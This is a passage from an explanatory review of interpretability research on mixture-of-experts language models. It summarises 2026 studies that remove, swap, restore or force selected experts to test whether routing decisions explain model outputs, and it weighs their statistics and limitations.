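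Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the two kinds of router in otherwise identical models with four layers of 256 experts, trained on Wikipedia articles. The average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 12.57 with the cosine router and 12.45 with the ordinary one. Two measures of how well the experts specialised were also similar. They conclude that specialisation depends mainly on the training procedure, including the load balancing, and that the advantage of cosine routing is that one can inspect each decision directly.

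An inspection reveals how similar a token is to an anchor. The anchor starts as a random direction, and training turns it into another list of 512 numbers with no obvious meaning. The explanation "The token went to expert 37 because it was close to anchor 37" is faithful, but to understand it we still have to look at which other tokens are close to that anchor. The word "semantic" is also a little too strong, because 44 to 54 per cent of the specialisation in these models was grammatical.

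Another approach is to use many more experts, so that each one handles less. The autoencoder for gpt-oss-20b distinguishes 131,072 features per layer, which is 4,096 for each of the 32 experts if divided evenly. The people who built the autoencoder chose the number of features, but any plausible count would be far larger than the number of experts. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons and labels were clearest in the models that use the smallest fraction of their experts for each token, although these models also differ in other ways.

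MoE-X, a 2025 design, combines many experts with constraints that encourage interpretable roles. Lasy and colleagues say it makes routing somewhat interpretable, and that another design, Monet, also becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. They add that MoE-X needs more experts than the leading open models have, and more than is efficient for the computing power it uses.

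## What happens when a chosen expert is removed or replaced

A routing log doesn't show whether other experts would have led to the same output. Several studies from 2026 tested this by switching off selected experts or making the router pick different ones. The effects ranged from almost no change to clearly different text.

### Do routing statistics show which experts matter?

Developers sometimes make a model smaller by deleting the experts that seem least important. They judge importance from routing statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tests whether these statistics predict how much a particular output depends on an expert. The workshop paper covers OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers select four to eight experts per layer for each token.

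They examined five layers of each model and four statistics for each expert: how often the router selects it, its average selection weight when it is active, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. That makes 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. For each combination, the test worked as follows:

1. Take 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles.
2. At each position, rank the selected experts by the statistic.
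3. Set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, leave the other experts unchanged, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
4. Restore that expert and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.

Loss measures the quality of a prediction. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and is measured in nats. When the loss rises by 1 nat, that probability falls to 37 per cent of its earlier value, and when it rises by 0.1 nats, the probability falls by about a tenth.

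If a statistic identifies the important experts, step 3 should raise the loss more than step 4. Engmann and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 58 of every 100 positions.

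No statistic passed in any of the 60 combinations. Because so many tests would produce some false alarms, the researchers accepted only differences that chance would produce less than 0.25 per cent of the time and that a second test confirmed. The largest d was 0.222, for the variation in activations at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, and it failed the second test. The researchers then ranked the experts by the selection weight each received for the token in question, instead of by an average over many tokens. They report that this predicted importance only at OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231.

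The contrast between 0.222 and 0.231 is weaker than it looks, because neither model's result on the second test would meet the 0.01 threshold that the paper uses for its selection-weight tests. The p-value is 0.036 for Qwen and 0.019 for OLMoE.

The tests could also have missed weak effects. With 200 positions, a true d of 0.2 would pass the main test only about four times in ten. There may be a weak tendency, since d was positive in 14 of 15 cases when ranking by the size of the activations (average 0.065) and in 13 of 15 when ranking by the token's own selection weight (average 0.08). A larger selection weight probably makes an expert slightly more likely to matter, but the effect is far too small to explain a single output.

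### Experts that work without making a difference

In a second experiment, Engmann and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the eight experts OLMoE selects in a layer, starting with the one with the largest weight. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, averaged over 500 positions. Layer 15 is the last layer.

| Layer | One expert removed | Seven of eight removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
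| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 |

A rise in loss of 0.083 nats corresponds to an 8 per cent lower probability for the next token, and a rise of 0.431 to a 35 per cent lower one. Removing one expert at the last layer raises the loss about as much as removing seven at layer 9. Engmann and colleagues conclude that methods for deleting experts succeed in the earlier layers because removing almost any expert there is harmless.

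Most of the increase in loss falls on a small share of the tokens, which the averages don't show. Even at the last layer, with seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 nats. But at one position in twenty, the loss rose by 2.6 nats or more, which leaves the next token with at most 7 per cent of its earlier probability.

Experts in earlier layers do contribute to the computation, as the door skill did for the household robot. In both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger selection weights moved the token's vector further at every layer the researchers checked. But the choice of experts often made no difference to the prediction, presumably because the remaining experts or later layers supplied the same information.

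Setting an expert's output to zero gives later layers incomplete sums that they never received during training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input and not from the loss of the expert's contribution. This would make experts look more important than they are, so it can't easily explain why removing them does so little damage in the earlier layers. It could account for part of the 0.431 at the last layer. Replacing the expert's output with its average would be a less disruptive test.

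Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran a small test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At one layer, they removed an expert that many religious words share, on prompts where the router had selected it. This lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a comparable expert did, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.62 points lower to 0.04 points higher. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. They have not yet tested removing a whole path.

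### Swapping all the selected experts

Removing an expert shows whether the model needs it, but not whether the router made a good choice. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the selected experts with alternatives that require the same amount of computation. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight selected experts in one layer with each of 32 other sets of eight in turn. They created these sets by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then ran the rest of the model as usual and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

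The results for the last layer depend on how predictable the token is. The table groups tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets:

| Average probability | Share of tokens (%) | Router's set is best of 33 (%) | Probability with router's set (%) | Probability with best set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7 | 51.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 77.9 | 88.9 |
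| 0.5 or less | 6.9 | 0.8 | 40.2 | 60.6 |

The choice of experts hardly matters for almost four tokens in five, but for the least predictable tokens, which Yoon and colleagues call "fragile", another set would have raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. This gap was 11.4 points in Qwen3's first layer and ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points at the last layers of three other models. Removing experts in OLMoE likewise does most of its damage at a few positions.

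The gap exaggerates how badly the router does, because the best of 33 sets is only known afterwards and would beat a typical set even if the router chose sensibly. On fragile tokens, the router's set ranked first less often than chance would predict (0.8 against 3 per cent) but in the top ten slightly more often (36.7 against 30 per cent), so its choices look middling rather than bad. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that the next token in a correct solution may have been sampled by luck.

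They trace the problem to training. The model computes its loss only with the experts that ran, so the gradient contains no information about how the others would have done on that token. Load balancing spreads tokens across the experts but doesn't supply this information, because it depends only on how much the router uses each expert. A router can therefore keep making a choice that has never been compared with the alternatives.

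To test whether the router could choose better experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last router, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters. They trained it on about 2,200 solved problems, favouring sets of experts that predicted the difficult tokens better. They then gave the original and retrained models 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, with 160 attempts at each. They scored the models by pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct.

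For both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, the retrained model scored slightly higher at most values of K. Since nothing else in the model changed, the difference must come from how that layer chooses and weights experts. Yoon and colleagues call the shifts small and treat them as proof that such an effect exists, not as a way to improve routing. Their error bands cover random variation between attempts, but not the choice of problems or the random seed of the retraining, so it is not certain that retraining improves scores in general.

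### Tracing a fact to one expert or to a pair

In factual recall, researchers can ask whether one expert supplies the answer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as a false one. Their method restores contributions instead of removing them:

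1. Run the model normally and save what a layer's experts contribute at the last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Virginia State Route 33", which reduces the lead of "Virginia" over "Milan".
3. Put the saved contribution of the whole layer into the noisy run, and measure how much of the lead returns.
4. Repeat this with the saved contribution of a single expert.

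For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on 128 others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 restored 0.901 points of the lead, multiplying the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 2.5. Expert 69 alone restored 0.463 points, or 51.4 per cent of the layer's effect. Using the expert's contribution from a different fact instead restored nothing (−0.032), so the expert seems to carry information about the specific fact.

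Even so, saying that expert 69 supplied the answer would overstate its role. Restoring it never made the true answer the top-ranked next token again. On average, it ranked about third among the active experts in how much restoring it helped, so for many facts another expert in the layer helped more.

In Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts per layer, the single-expert account fails. Layer 19 restored 0.457 points, but the best candidate expert restored only 0.099, 0.175 less than the other active expert. The pair the router selected restored 0.303 points more than random pairs did. Explaining these answers would therefore require identifying the pair. Lu and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the difference between the models to the number of experts, because the models also differ in training and in which facts passed the filters.

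Restoring a contribution shows that it can bring back part of an answer, not that the model needs it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the model needs particular experts. It locates the experts for a question by using the fact that a model may answer correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching off these experts broke the answer significantly more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. The method worked markedly less well for questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of the languages. The paper speculates that this may be because such knowledge is more robust to removal.

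### Does it matter which expert runs?

The strongest effects of single experts come from very small models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert responds to only one direction of the token's vector and writes along only one direction. Removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" after the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

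They also blocked experts that they had labelled by the words each one promotes. Blocking a "temporal" expert lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7 per cent, and blocking a "geographic" one lowered the probability of place names by 23.2 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had practically no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. An expert can therefore be labelled correctly and still not affect a given output.

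Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control. The models use about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would rarely have run anyway. Removing a different selected expert would have been a fairer comparison. It is also unclear how far the results apply to large models, in which each expert is a whole network.

Athmaram and colleagues made a fairer comparison in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They forced either experts associated with religion or random experts into the selected set and controlled their weights. At a weight of 0.42, close to what a top-ranked expert normally gets, the religion experts raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its usual value, or about 1 per cent. Random experts didn't raise it. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, even the religion experts had no effect. So which expert is selected matters,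 but mainly when its weight is large.

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for "driver" experts, whose router scores affect the output most when perturbed. They reduced these experts' scores, for example by a fifth, and measured accuracy on whole tests. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 80.1 to 75.2 per cent in Mixtral, from 84.6 to 75.8 in DeepSeek-MoE and from 81.2 to 75.0 in Qwen-MoE. On the MMLU exam, the losses were 1 point or less.

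These figures should be treated with some caution. The paper also reports results from increasing the scores of the driver experts and, separately, of "domain" experts, which the router favours for one kind of task. For mathematics, the two sets of results are identical to four decimal places in all three models, although the two groups gave different results when their scores were reduced. The identical results may be a copying error. The paper also includes no comparison with random experts that are equally active, so any disturbance to the router might cause similar losses.

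Herbst and colleagues give experts in OLMoE labels that describe narrow jobs, such as closing LaTeX brackets. They tested the labels of 30 experts in a different way. For each label, they generated 20 test cases with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that it should promote. They ranked the experts in the layer by how much each directly contributed to the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80 per cent of cases.

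The check by Herbst and colleagues suggests that their labels predict when the router selects an expert. It can't show that the output depends on the expert, because nobody removed the expert. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the labels capture the model's true causal mechanics. The numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so every selected expert is among the top eight contributors. An average expert goes unselected 87.5 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent on the control prompts is unremarkable.

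### Where the router's scores come from

All these experiments start from the router's choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, asked what produced that choice. Because a token's vector is a running total, the router's score for an expert splits into one part for the token's starting vector and one for each layer that has added to it. (The model rescales the vector before it reaches the router, and the method treats this scaling factor as fixed.)

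Suppose a router chooses between two experts, and their scores break down as follows:

| Source | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| The token's starting vector | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attention layers | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Earlier expert layers | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The router picks A because of the earlier expert layers. Without their contributions, B would score higher, 1.0 to 0.5. A source that added the same amount to both scores, even 5, would not affect the choice. Li and colleagues therefore measure a source's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts.

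They applied this to short web texts in four models. In OLMoE, the token's starting vector strongly influences the first two expert layers, but its influence then fades quickly. Attention has more influence than earlier experts in the first four layers. After that, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually matter most, and some influence routing many layers later.

A few experts account for much of this. When Li and colleagues removed the contribution of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 from later scores, the ranking of the selected experts changed considerably in layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing any other layer 1 expert's contribution changed the rankings only slightly. Expert 9 also controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and the two strongly influence layer 5 and later layers only when both are active.

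This lets us attribute a router's choice of expert mainly to what another expert wrote several layers earlier. It identifies where the information behind the choice came from, but not what that information represents. The features that Lasy and colleagues use describe what a router responds to, so combining the two methods could show both.

An expert can strongly influence later routing without strongly influencing the output. Removing seven of the eight selected experts in OLMoE's layer 1 raises the loss by only 0.068 nats on average. If expert 9 was often among the seven removed, the later routers must have selected noticeably different experts while the model's predictions stayed similar.

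### From single tokens to longer outputs

A choice of experts can affect more than the next token if the resulting text influences what the model writes later. Athmaram and colleagues tested this with the colon, which Qwen3-30B-A3B routes through different experts depending on its use. They first recorded which experts most often ranked first for the colon in clock times. Then they gave the model Python code ending in something like "total:", where it would normally write a type such as "int". They added a constant to the router scores of the clock-time experts in 32 layers to force the model to use those experts instead.

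When the path was forced, digits made up 79 per cent of the model's output, compared with 9 per cent normally and 2 per cent on a random path. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens still gave 60 per cent, probably because digits already in the text make further digits more likely.

The results for topics were different. A path based on words about money made such words 3.6 times as probable as a random path did, but they still made up only about 1 per cent of the generated text. Ye and colleagues found groups of related tokens on shared paths, but this is not enough to show that a path determines what the model writes about.

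The forced experts also received far more weight than usual, about 0.96 instead of 0.42. The experiment shows what these experts can do when they dominate a layer, which may be more than they do when the router selects them normally. In OLMoE, the same method produced extra digits only when the researchers kept the total weight of the selected experts at its normal level. Digits then rose from 4 to 28 per cent.

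None of these studies follows a language-model agent through a series of actions, such as searching a folder, editing a file and running a program. The longest outputs are the mathematics solutions in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, which could run to 8,192 tokens and were scored only on the final answer. One could restart an agent many times from the same state, with and without a particular expert, and count how often its next action changes. The repetitions are necessary because an agent that samples its words at random will sometimes act differently even without any intervention.
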